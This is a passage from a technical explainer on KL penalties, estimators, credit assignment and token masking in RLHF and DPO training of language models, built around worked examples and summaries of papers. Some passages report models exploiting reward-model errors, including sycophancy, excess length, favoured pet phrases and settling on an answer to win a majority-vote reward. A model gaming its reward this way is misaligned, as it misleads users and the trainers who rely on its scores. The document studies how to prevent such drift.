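The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to matching the target distribution $\pi^*$, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) recommends thinking about it this way.

In the target distribution, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their ratio from the reference model. With $\beta=0.5$, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^2$, about 7.4.

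### Effects on the greeting and the closing phrase

Suppose the reward is 1 for the right Eiffel Tower date and 0 otherwise, the reference model gets the date right half the time, and $\beta=0.5$. The ideal share of right dates is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{2}}{0.5\,e^{2}+0.5}\approx 0.88$$

Suppose the reference model adds the closing phrase after 50% of right dates and 30% of wrong ones. For a given date, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same with and without the phrase, so it cancels, and the ideal model keeps both rates. But the ideal model gives the right date 88.1% of the time instead of 50%, so the phrase's overall frequency rises from 40% to $0.881\times0.5+0.119\times0.3$, or 47.6%.

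A greeting comes before the date and can influence it. For an opening $g$, the ideal probability is

$$\pi^*(g\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,g\big]$$

which favours openings that the reference model tends to continue with a high-reward answer. Suppose it greets the user half the time and gives the right date in 60% of answers with a greeting and 40% of those without. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is then 4.83 with the greeting and 3.56 without it, so the greeting's ideal frequency rises from 50% to 57.6%.

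Both frequencies have risen by 7.6 points, but only the greeting's probability has changed at the position where the model chooses it. The greeting contributes to the reward, so this is the legitimate kind of change described earlier.

### A rewarded phrase still pays

The ideal solution leaves the frequency of the closing phrase unchanged only if the reward ignores the phrase. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for the right date and another 0.1 for the phrase, and the reference model uses the phrase half the time, whatever date it gives. The ideal frequencies are then as follows.

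| $\beta$ | Right date | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 88.1% |

Each feature's log-odds rise by its reward divided by $\beta$, so the date's shift is ten times the phrase's at any $\beta$. A low $\beta$ can still do avoidable damage, because the phrase can keep getting more common after the date is nearly always right. In this example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 barely improves accuracy but makes the phrase 15 percentage points more common.

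GRPO's normalization further weakens the penalty relative to the reward. In the earlier case where every date is right and half the answers contain the phrase, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies the reward for the phrase by 20 but leaves the penalty unchanged. A $\beta$ of 0.5 there restrains the phrase only as much as a $\beta$ of 0.025 would without normalization.

In practice, models trained with the penalty do exploit errors in reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, cite excessive length and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They propose lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain, by replacing $r$ with

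$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the plausible values of the reward, such as the scores from several reward models. If one reward model gives the phrase 0.2 points and another gives it none, the mean is 0.1. With $\beta=0.05$, the adjusted reward is 0.034, and the phrase's ideal frequency is 66% instead of 88%. If both give it 0.1, the adjustment does nothing, so it can't remove a bias that all the reward models share. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no training runs.

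### Why training falls short of the ideal

A real model can't take on every distribution, and it reaches its final state through many noisy updates. The penalty helps with the noise, but slowly. In the earlier example, chance moved the closing phrase from 0.5 to 0.6 and the reward didn't pull it back. For a choice between two options, the penalty pulls the phrase's logit back by

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

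which is about $0.097\beta$ per answer when $p=0.6$. With $\beta=0.05$ and four answers per group, the pull is about 0.02 per group, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. If the phrase stayed at 0.6, the accumulated pull would need roughly 2,500 groups to outgrow the noise.

Dymetman explains how a weak penalty can also reduce variety. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal solution approaches the "filtered model" as $\beta$ shrinks. The filtered model is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in their original proportions. A real model usually can only approximate it.

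In Dymetman's example there are five possible responses, three of them right. One model is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same response in 88% of cases. Calculating the objective from these numbers shows that the second model scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the gain in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for the extra divergence. If its most common response happens to end with "I hope this helps", that phrase will appear in at least 88% of its output, even though the reward never covered it.

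The penalty can also favour changing a model's final answer over improving its reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that train without known answers and earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own samples. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, changing the few tokens of the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. A model therefore earns the reward with the least penalty by settling on one answer, right or wrong, and leaving its reasoning as it was.

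### K1, K3 and where to put them

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so software estimates the divergence from sampled ones. The two common estimators use $w_t$, the reference model's probability for the sampled token $y_t$ divided by the trained model's:

$$\mathrm{K1}_t=-\log w_t,\qquad \mathrm{K3}_t=w_t-1-\log w_t$$

K1 is the log-ratio used above. K3 adds $w_t-1$ to K1. This term averages zero over the trained model's own samples, so both estimators average to the true KL divergence. K3 is never negative, and it varies much less than K1 when the two models are close. If the phrase's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, K1 is 0.18 for an answer with the phrase and −0.22 for one without, while K3 is 0.016 and 0.027 respectively. Both average 0.020.

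A KL estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient, depending on whether it is used in the reward or the loss. Early RLHF recipes subtracted the estimate from the reward and treated it as a constant. GRPO includes it in the loss and differentiates it directly.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using responses sampled from the current model and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

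| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | That of the intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased by an extra term | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of the reversed KL divergence at each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss fails because, as explained earlier, the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. The term adds noise to the gradient but does not penalize divergence from the reference model.

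K3 in the loss does restrain the model, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that its average gradient is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the intended penalty with the two models swapped. For a choice between two options, the pull on the logit is $\beta(p-p_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The swapped penalty is worse than the intended one at stopping new habits but better at keeping old ones. If a new pet phrase rises from 0.1% to 50%, the intended penalty pulls it back with a strength of $1.73\beta$ and the swapped one with $0.50\beta$. If an old habit falls from 50% to 1%, the strengths are $0.045\beta$ and $0.49\beta$.

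With K3, however, nearly all the pull towards the old habit comes from the one response in a hundred that still shows it. A short run may contain few such responses, so the protection is erratic.

Several newer estimators correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps K3's value but uses the gradient of K2, an estimator equal to half the squared log-ratio.

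In the comparison by Shah and colleagues, putting K1 in the reward also produced better models than putting K3 in the loss. For Qwen with $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). The advantage therefore extends beyond the training domain, but its size there depends on the model.

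Raising $\beta$ lowered performance. Since the two placements penalize different divergences, the same $\beta$ may restrain the model more in one than in the other, which could explain part of K1's advantage. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show which setting better preserves wording that nobody judged.

Software can also compute the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, since both models already produce the full distribution. This has the same average as K1 and less noise. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used it with a weight of 0.01 to train a Norwegian model on scores from another language model. The judge scored correctness, style, safety, reasoning and conciseness, but not fluency as such. Fluency, measured by an automatic scorer, stayed at about 93% after the first 50 training steps. It was 92–94%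 with eight different judges, some of which wrote poor Norwegian.

In this encouraging example, a largely unrewarded quality survived reinforcement learning. But the judge's instructions mentioned readability, and there was no run without the penalty. Samuel and colleagues attribute the result to training on the model's own responses, which were already fluent.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

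The penalty requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on every response. It also limits large changes that the trainer may want. *DAPO* (2025) removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long written reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *DAPO* also uses a rule that checks the final answer, which gives the model less to exploit than a learned reward model would. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

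Without the penalty, most tokens may still change little, as the earlier measurements of a DAPO-trained model showed. But nothing then moves the model back toward the reference model if it picks up a habit by chance, or if the reward model gives slightly higher scores to responses that contain a particular phrase.

The evidence on whether the penalty helps outside the training task is mixed. *APO* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, found that models without the penalty learned faster at first, but their reasoning scores later declined. The model with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, with or without the usual penalty, and that the usual penalty did even worse outside the training domain. The paper recommends the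 swapped divergence, which works like continuing to train on the reference model's own answers.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a partial explanation of such conflicts. In its theoretical model, the penalty preserves variety but reduces training accuracy. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the reference model is already capable, but if the reference model is weak, the penalty limits improvement.

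### Varying the penalty by token

A single $\beta$ applies the same restraint to every token. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces TDPO, which adds an explicit KL term at each token to the DPO loss. Its second version achieved higher reward than DPO for a given divergence, although weighting the new term more heavily made training slower and harder. When *TGDPO* (2025) compared the methods on three tests of general response quality, TDPO scored about the same as DPO. Controlling the divergence more closely therefore seems to do little harm to quality, but these tests didn't measure whether it also reduced collateral drift.

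Other methods vary the strength of the penalty. Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, multiply it at each position by a mask $m_t$ between 0 and 1. The ideal probability of a token is then

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta\,m_t}\right)$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the expected reward if the reference model continues from that token. With $\beta=0.5$ and a mask of 0.1, the token behaves as if $\beta$ were 0.05. A phrase worth 0.1 points would then go to 88% instead of 55%.

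*SparsePO* is meant to allow such movement. Its premise is that only a few tokens need to stay close to the reference model, and that freeing the rest produces more varied responses. The masks come from the reference model's internal activations or are learned during training, without information about which span an annotator judged. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, the versions with learned masks moved much further from the reference model than any other method they tested. In one of these versions, the share of tokens masked out of the reward term fell from about 80% to as little as 20% during training, so the reward applied to more tokens.

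Other variants loosen the penalty for some tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps it on tokens essential to the reasoning and removes it from redundant ones once a response exceeds its length limit. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) got its best results by applying the penalty only to tokens that had a positive advantage and on which the model was becoming more certain.

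To prevent collateral drift, a trainer needs the opposite arrangement, with a strong penalty on unjudged tokens and a weak one on the judged span. Zhao and colleagues give the general form, which has a separate coefficient $\beta_t$ at each position. In the example above, a coefficient of 0.05 at the date and 0.5 at the closing phrase would make the date right over 99.9% of the time and raise the phrase's probability only to 55%. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related argument that, when total divergence is limited, moving it from tokens that don't affect the reward to tokens that do should increase the reward.

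This scheme requires knowing which tokens were judged. A strong penalty on every token before the date would also suppress useful openings, such as the greeting that made a correct answer more likely.

### Does the penalty make summaries neutral?

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue that the penalty itself causes a form of collateral drift. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles that expressed clear emotion. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied RLHF using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with three values of $\beta$. A fixed classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. Lower variance in these scores meant that the summaries were more uniform in sentiment, and usually more neutral.

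| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (reference model) | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

Three annotators who looked at 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF ones more neutral, so the drift is probably real. The evidence about its cause is much weaker.

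On emotional words, about 82% of the KL penalty's attribution was negative, compared with 58% for the reward model and 75% for PPO's clipping. Negative attribution is meant to show that a part of the objective suppressed a word. The headline claim is that the penalty accounts for 82% of all the negative attribution, but the published table gives each part its own total of 100%, so the 82% isn't the penalty's share of the suppression. If the three parts had equal total attribution, the penalty would account for 0.82/2.15, or 38%, of the negative attribution. The paper doesn't report the size of each part's total attribution.

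The attribution method has a more basic problem, which is how it takes the derivative of each part of the objective with respect to each word's log-probability. The paper defines the KL part as $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so its derivative is 1 for every word, whether "devastating" or "the". The reward part is the score of a finished summary, which is a fixed number, so its derivative is zero. Taken literally, these definitions can't show that the penalty singles out emotional words or that the reward model doesn't. The software may have computed something else that the paper doesn't describe.

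The trend with $\beta$ is better evidence, because the researchers changed the penalty and measured the result. In theory, a stronger penalty should eventually bring the trained model back towards the reference model, which had the highest variance. Yet each increase in $\beta$ lowered the variance, taking it further from the reference model's. The ideal solution allows this over a limited range of $\beta$, but an error in the penalty or unstable training could also produce it. The paper reports neither the measured KL divergence nor repeated runs, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

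The experiment also had no run with $\beta=0$, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward. If annotators disagree about emotional summaries, a reward model may learn to score neutral ones higher, and training would then suppress emotion even without a penalty. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may contribute.

As a remedy, they relaxed the penalty on emotional words. With $\beta=0.1$, cutting the penalty on those words by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and halving it raised the variance to 0.167. This supports the idea that the penalty, as they implemented it, affected sentiment. It doesn't show that emotional words were the right words to target, because halving the penalty on every word ($\beta=0.05$) restored more of the variance (0.184) with almost the same overlap with human-written summaries.

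## Dividing the reward among tokens and masking the rest

A KL penalty discourages large changes to token probabilities but doesn't affect which tokens receive the reward. A trainer can instead give tokens different shares of the advantage, or use a loss mask to remove some of them from the training objective. The choice depends on what the trainer knows. With only a total score, the trainer has to estimate the shares. If someone has marked the judged spans, the trainer can mask everything outside them. Without marks, the trainer needs a rule for what to mask, such as very common words.

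### Estimating credit from one score

Attention-based credit, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the reward among tokens in proportion to attention weights that the reward model has already computed. The reward model produces its score at the last token, and the weights indicate how much that position draws on each earlier one. Suppose an Eiffel Tower answer scores 1.1, with 10% of the attention on the greeting, 70% on the fact and 20% on the closing phrase. The closing phrase then receives 0.22, even if deleting it would lower the score by only 0.1. Chen and colleagues also object that attention may not reflect what a token contributes.

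Reward redistribution, also from 2024, scores the response as it grows and gives each token the resulting change:

$$r_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{<t})$$

This assumes that the reward model can score unfinished text, although it usually trains only on complete responses. Suppose the score is 0.5 before the answer begins, 0.6 after the greeting, 1.0 after the right date and 1.1 after the closing phrase. With the wrong date, the last two scores are 0 and 0.1. The closing phrase adds 0.1 to the score in both cases, so its reward is 0.1. A whole-response reward would give it 1.1 or 0.1, depending on a date it didn't affect.

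Redistribution removes noise from the credit given to the closing phrase, but keeps the reward model's preference for it. A token should also get credit for later rewards that it may have influenced, so its credit is the sum of the changes in reward from its position $t$ onwards, which is $r(x,y)-r(x,y_{<t})$. The subtracted term depends only on the text before $t$, so it is a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. Redistribution in this form therefore favours the same features as the whole-response reward.

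Another approach divides the reward using Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over different orders of adding the tokens to the response. Calculating these values requires the reward model to score many fragments, most of them ungrammatical. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a Shapley-based method called SCAR increased the time per training step from 11.7 to 27.0 seconds.

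Segment-level methods treat a group of tokens as one unit, so they have fewer shares to estimate. A whole phrase or sentence is also easier for a reward model to score than a single token. But all tokens in a segment share its credit, so if a segment contains both the date and the closing phrase, these methods can't credit them separately.

### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues' method, S2T-RLHF, divides the reward among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. It needs no marked spans and leaves the reward model unchanged. For each sentence, it makes up to three variants, each with one word deleted, and the reward model scores the whole response again with each variant. A regression relates the changes in score to the changes in the sentence's internal representation, which gives the sentence's influence vector.

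A bargaining formula then converts the vectors into shares of the reward. In the simplest case, where the vectors are at right angles, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector. If the lengths are 4 for the fact, 0.5 for the closing phrase and 0 for the greeting, the shares are 89%, 11% and 0%.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on which words the software deletes. It normally deletes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so in "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" it could delete "opened" but not the date, which is a numeral. It also discards variants that remove a whole sentence, so a one-word greeting gets an influence of zero, whatever its real effect on the score.

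Within each sentence, a small network that trains alongside the language model gives every token a non-negative weight. The final advantage combines these weights with the original one:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(w_t/\bar w\big)\Big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the reward, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets how much the shares matter. With $\lambda=0.5$, a token with no share still gets at least half of the response's advantage. Every token's advantage also has the same sign as the response's, so training still lowers the probability of a correct sentence in a bad response, but less strongly.

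Unequal weights can create drift that a uniform advantage would not, because the zero-gradient result for irrelevant choices requires each choice to have the same weight. Suppose the model adds the closing phrase to half its answers, and in right answers the phrase's first token gets an advantage of 0.8 while the token that ends the response gets 1.2. The average push on the phrase's logit is $0.5\times0.8\times0.5-0.5\times1.2\times0.5=-0.1$, even though the reward does not depend on the phrase.

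Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the S2T-RLHF model's responses won 53% of comparisons against the ordinary RLHF model's and lost 36.5%. The method also seemed to make training steadier. Early in training, the average step-to-step change in the objective fell from 0.011 to 0.001, but the reported spreads are larger than these averages, so this evidence is weak.

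Late in training, the method had moved the model further from its starting point than ordinary RLHF had, with an average KL divergence from the reference model of 0.0084 compared with 0.0052. Giving credit only by sentence led to 0.0062, and refining it only by token led to 0.0090. These figures cover whole responses, so we can't tell from them whether the extra change fell on judged text. Each training step took 81.5% longer than in ordinary RLHF, mostly because the reward model had to score the variants.

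### Masking around marked spans

If the judged span is known, the trainer can multiply each token's advantage by a mask $m_t$, which is 1 inside the span and 0 elsewhere. The masked tokens still serve as context for later tokens. In the Eiffel Tower answers, the seven factual tokens keep their advantage of +1 or −1, and the greeting and closing phrase get 0. The mask removes the random pushes on the closing phrase and any direct reward for it from a quirk of the reward model.

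The mask has to cover the token that ends the response as well as the closing phrase, because after the date the model produces either that token or the start of the phrase. If the mask covers only "I hope this helps.", right answers that stop after the date make stopping more likely, and right answers that include the phrase do nothing to offset this. The phrase would then become rarer after right dates.

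Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, apply masks to sentences in preference pairs. Their procedure is as follows.

1. The model being trained writes several responses to each question.
2. A second model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as correct or hallucinated, meaning that it contains invented or false information.
3. The response with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one, and the response with the lowest share becomes the rejected one.
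4. DPO then uses only the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

If $s_i(y)$ is sentence $i$'s part of the sum $s(y)$ in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}s_i(y_c)-\beta\sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}}s_j(y_r)\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose the chosen response gives the tower's date and location (Paris) correctly but its height (500 metres) incorrectly, while the rejected response gives the wrong date and the right location. Ordinary DPO would make the false height more likely and the rejected response's true sentence about Paris less likely. Mask-DPO ignores both of those sentences. It makes the two correct sentences in the chosen response more likely and the wrong date in the rejected response less likely.

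Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others about unseen topics. The share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. However, ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and graded this test. With FactScore, a separate fact-checking method, the scores were 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%, so Mask-DPO's advantage over DPO falls from 9.1 points to 2.1.

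The mask didn't prevent other changes. On a separate test that asked for biographies, the share of claims that were correct rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the model also made far fewer claims. The average number of correct claims per answer fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and the number of incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2. Some users would welcome that trade, but the labels covered only whether each sentence was correct, not how much the model should say.

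In one variant, which went wrong in the opposite direction, the researchers gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen responses but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the model wrote 2.4 times as many sentences in its test answers as the original model did, and only 39.4% of its sentences were correct, a lower share than before training. The chosen and rejected responses probably differed in style and length as well as accuracy, and a mask that selects sentences by correctness can't remove the differences in style and length.

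Mask-DPO also handles sentences without facts poorly. By its definitions, "I hope this helps." counts as correct because it contains no hallucination, so the phrase stays in the loss when it appears in a chosen response and drops out when it appears in a rejected one. In the earlier example of DPO on fixed pairs, where the phrase was more common in the data than in the model's own output, pushes of +0.4 and −0.4 partly cancelled. Mask-DPO would keep only the +0.4 push.

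Gu and colleagues sampled the pairs from the model itself, which largely avoids this problem at the start of training because the phrase is then about as common in the data as in the model's output. When they used another model's responses instead, the share of correct sentences reached only 59.4%. A more general remedy is to give sentences that make no factual claim a third label and mask them in both responses.

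### Training on the token where a phrase begins

A known pet phrase is easier to mark than a factual error, because software can search for it. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search to remove words and phrases that a model writes far more often than people do. While the model writes a story, the software looks for items on a list. When one appears, the software returns to the token where it began and collects other plausible tokens for that position. The resulting training example contains the text before that position, one rejected token and several chosen ones. For the closing phrase, the text would end after the date and the rejected token would be "I".

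Their training method, final-token preference optimization (FTPO), changes the prediction at that one position. Let $z_c$ and $z_r$ be the logits of a chosen token and the rejected token. The main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\log\big(1+e^{\,m-(z_c-z_r)}\big)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

This pushes each chosen logit above the rejected one until the gap reaches a margin $m$. The weight $w_c$ shrinks as the gap approaches the margin and is zero once the gap reaches it. Two further terms penalize squared changes in the logits relative to the reference model. One applies weakly to the chosen and rejected tokens and does not penalize small changes, and the other applies strongly to the rest of the vocabulary.

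Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on Gemma-3-12B, using lists of different lengths. They used a language model to score the long-form stories and measured lexical diversity relative to the original model.

| Training | List length | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | Long-form writing | Lexical diversity | Reduction in listed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0% | 88.8% | 51.3 | 100 | – |
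| FTPO | 2,000 | 55.9% | 87.6% | 47.5 | 101 | 92% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 54.1% | 84.7% | 36.6 | 91 | 82% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 59.2% | 88.9% | 52.3 | 95 | 83% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 57.1% | 86.4% | 26.9 | 74 | 81% |

FTPO removed more of the listed items than DPO and did less damage. But both methods trained on the same final-token pairs, so the experiment compares two losses and doesn't test one token against a whole response. Part of DPO's damage came from its low $\beta$ of 0.1. With $\beta=1$ and a list of 1,000 items, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 75% of the listed items, compared with 94% for FTPO.

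Training on a single token can still damage the model's writing. When the researchers effectively disabled the margin cut-off, the writing-quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. Without the penalty on changes to the chosen and rejected logits, the score fell to 39.7. A much stronger penalty preserved quality but removed only 56% of the listed items. Limiting how far the logits can move therefore matters at least as much as choosing which token to train on.

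The method also acts on the first token of a phrase, and other sentences may start with the same token. Rejecting "I" after the date makes "I can also tell you its height" less likely there too, unless the training data contain enough examples to separate the two contexts.

### Masks that follow a rule

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) count the tokens in 4,000 preference pairs and leave out of the DPO loss every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. These are mostly punctuation, formatting and words such as "the" and "of". The method requires no marked spans or list of phrases. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, 69 token types make up 55.1% of the tokens in responses and 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair share.

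To test whether frequent tokens matter to the judgement, the researchers edited pairs of responses and had an existing reward model rank them. Its rankings matched the human labels 67.8% of the time on full responses and 51.7% of the time, close to chance, on fragments made only of frequent tokens. But reward models don't normally read strings of commas and articles, so this result is weak evidence about those tokens in context. It is fairer to compare deleting the frequent tokens, which reduced agreement to 61.4%, with deleting the same number of tokens at random, which reduced it to 56.7%.

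Masking about 50 token types during training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 50.4% with ordinary DPO to 53.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 49.7% to 52.8%. Masking 50 random types instead gave Llama 50.2%. The result depends heavily on the threshold. Llama's win rate was 48.2% with 25 types masked and 42.7% with 100, both worse than with no mask. Because the method helped Llama at only one of three thresholds, it needs replication on other data.

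The mask also changes how strongly DPO trains the remaining tokens. DPO gives a pair more weight when the model doesn't yet separate the two responses well. If the remaining tokens and the frequent tokens each contribute 1 to the margin between the responses, the weight before the factor $\beta$ is $\sigma(-2)=0.12$. Masking the frequent tokens raises it to $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. Some of the mask's effect may therefore come from stronger updates on the remaining tokens.

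Frequency is a poor guide to what people judged. Saini and colleagues list the frequent tokens in another preference dataset, including the digits 0 to 5, using the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, which splits numbers into digits. Masking these tokens would still allow training on the digits that differ between 1889 and 1899, but a comparison between 2012 and 2015 would lose all direct signal from the date. The list also includes "I" and the token that ends a response, so masking would cover the choice between stopping and "I hope this helps", but not the start of "Hope this helps", which serves the same purpose.

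Another possible rule is to select tokens by position, because preference signals often appear early in a response. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues described earlier, DPO on only the first half of each response worked about as well as DPO on the whole. This would exclude many closing phrases from training without extra labelling. But the first half of the 14-token Eiffel Tower answer ends just before the date. If the right and wrong answers differ only in the date, their first halves are identical and DPO learns nothing from the pair.

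### Choosing tokens by their effect on old and new skills

Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, choose tokens by estimating what training on each one would do to the model. Their score has a term for adaptation, meaning progress on the new task, and a term for stability, meaning the preservation of existing skills:

$$\Phi_t=\langle\nabla\ell_t,\nabla J_{\mathrm{new}}\rangle+\lambda\,\langle\nabla\ell_t,\nabla J_{\mathrm{old}}\rangle$$

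Here $\ell_t$ is the token's contribution to the training loss, and $J_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $J_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the losses on the new task and on earlier skills. Each inner product is positive when a training step on the token would also lower the corresponding loss. The method computes $\nabla J_{\mathrm{new}}$ from 32 held-out examples of the new task. It adds to each token's score an estimate of how the token affects up to 32 later tokens through the model's attention, then keeps the highest-scoring half of the tokens.

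The data behind a model's earlier skills are usually unavailable, so the method replaces $J_{\mathrm{old}}$ with a weighted distance from the reference model:

$$J_{\mathrm{old}}\approx\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{ref},i})^2$$

The weight $F_i$ is a Fisher information value, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to parameter $i$. The researchers estimate it by having the reference model answer 1,000 prompts and averaging the squared gradients of the log-probabilities of its answers. The gradient of the distance is $F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{ref},i})$. If two parameters have both moved by 0.1 and their Fisher values are 100 and 1, the gradient is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A token whose update would move the first parameter back therefore scores much higher than one whose update would move the second back.

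This stand-in has two limits. At the first training step no parameter has moved, so the stability term is zero for every token. The 1,000 prompts come from the new training data, so a parameter that matters only for an unrelated skill may get a low Fisher value.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in DPO on general preference data. General accuracy is the average over four tests of science questions, common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The win rate is the average over two tests of response quality.

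| Model | General accuracy before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with AlphaToken | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, AlphaToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 62.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 32.1% | 36.7% |

The mask prevented 55% to 87% of the loss in general accuracy and still improved the win rates. The gains in retention are small, at 0.9 to 1.5 points with a standard deviation of about 0.5 across three runs, but all three models showed them.

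Supervised fine-tuning on code, which involves no reward, caused more forgetting and so gives a clearer test. Gemma's general accuracy fell from 51.2% to 45.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 50.3% with AlphaToken. Training on a random half of the tokens gave a combined score for general skills and coding of 48.8, compared with 52.0 for training on every token and 56.2 for AlphaToken. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't by itself explain AlphaToken's benefit.

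The Fisher term accounts for part of AlphaToken's gain in general accuracy. For Llama fine-tuned on code, general accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 43.2% with AlphaToken but no Fisher term, and 45.5% with the full method. On Gemma, selecting tokens by the adaptation part of the score alone gave better results on coding than selecting by the stability part alone (65.5% against 58.7%), but worse results on general skills (46.6% against 52.2%).

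AlphaToken is better suited to protecting skills than to removing pet phrases. In preference training, its 32 held-out examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. If the chosen responses in that dataset often end with "I hope this helps", training on that phrase lowers the loss on the held-out examples, so the phrase can get a high adaptation score. AlphaToken was also the slowest of four token-selection methods in preference training, taking 7.7 hours per pass through the data for Llama, compared with 5.6 for the fastest.

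### Why a masked token still changes

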